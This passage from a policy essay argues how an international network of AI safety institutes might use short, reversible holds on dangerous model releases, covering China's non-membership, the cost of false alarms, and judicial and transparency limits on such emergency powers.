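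China's absence limits what any measure could achieve. Its open models are some months behind the best American ones in hacking, so they would not catch up during a two-week hold. The hold might give banks and hospitals two more weeks to repair their systems, but it would not keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long. Membership alone would not have solved this, since China belonged to WHO in 2002 and still reported SARS late. Chinese laboratories joined the search for the cause of SARS when it was well under way, which suggests that the Network could invite Chinese experts to work on a particular emergency before anyone decides whether China should be a member.

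### False alarms and unaccountable power

A threshold will sometimes trigger action without good reason. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage trust and lead to pressure for weaker standards. The order of June 2026 may have been a false alarm. The best protection is to make the first step cheap and easy to reverse, as the central banks' daily dollar auctions of March 2023 were. A hold would cost more. Suppose it cost a company $300 million and would prevent $30 billion of damage if the danger were real. It would then be worth imposing if the chance of real danger were more than 1 per cent. This calculation leaves out the lost trust, so the institutes would still need to keep false alarms rare and publish their reasons for any they raised.

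Some people will object to officials having such power at all, as they did to the Fed's lending after 2008, and partly with good reason. Chatham House accepts that governments need emergency powers for AI but wants judicial limits and strict transparency rules to prevent misuse. For the institutes, this could mean that a hold ends automatically after 14 days, the company can challenge it in court from the first day, and the government publishes the evidence within a year. These safeguards would not delay the decision itself, and they would improve on the unpublished letter of June 2026.
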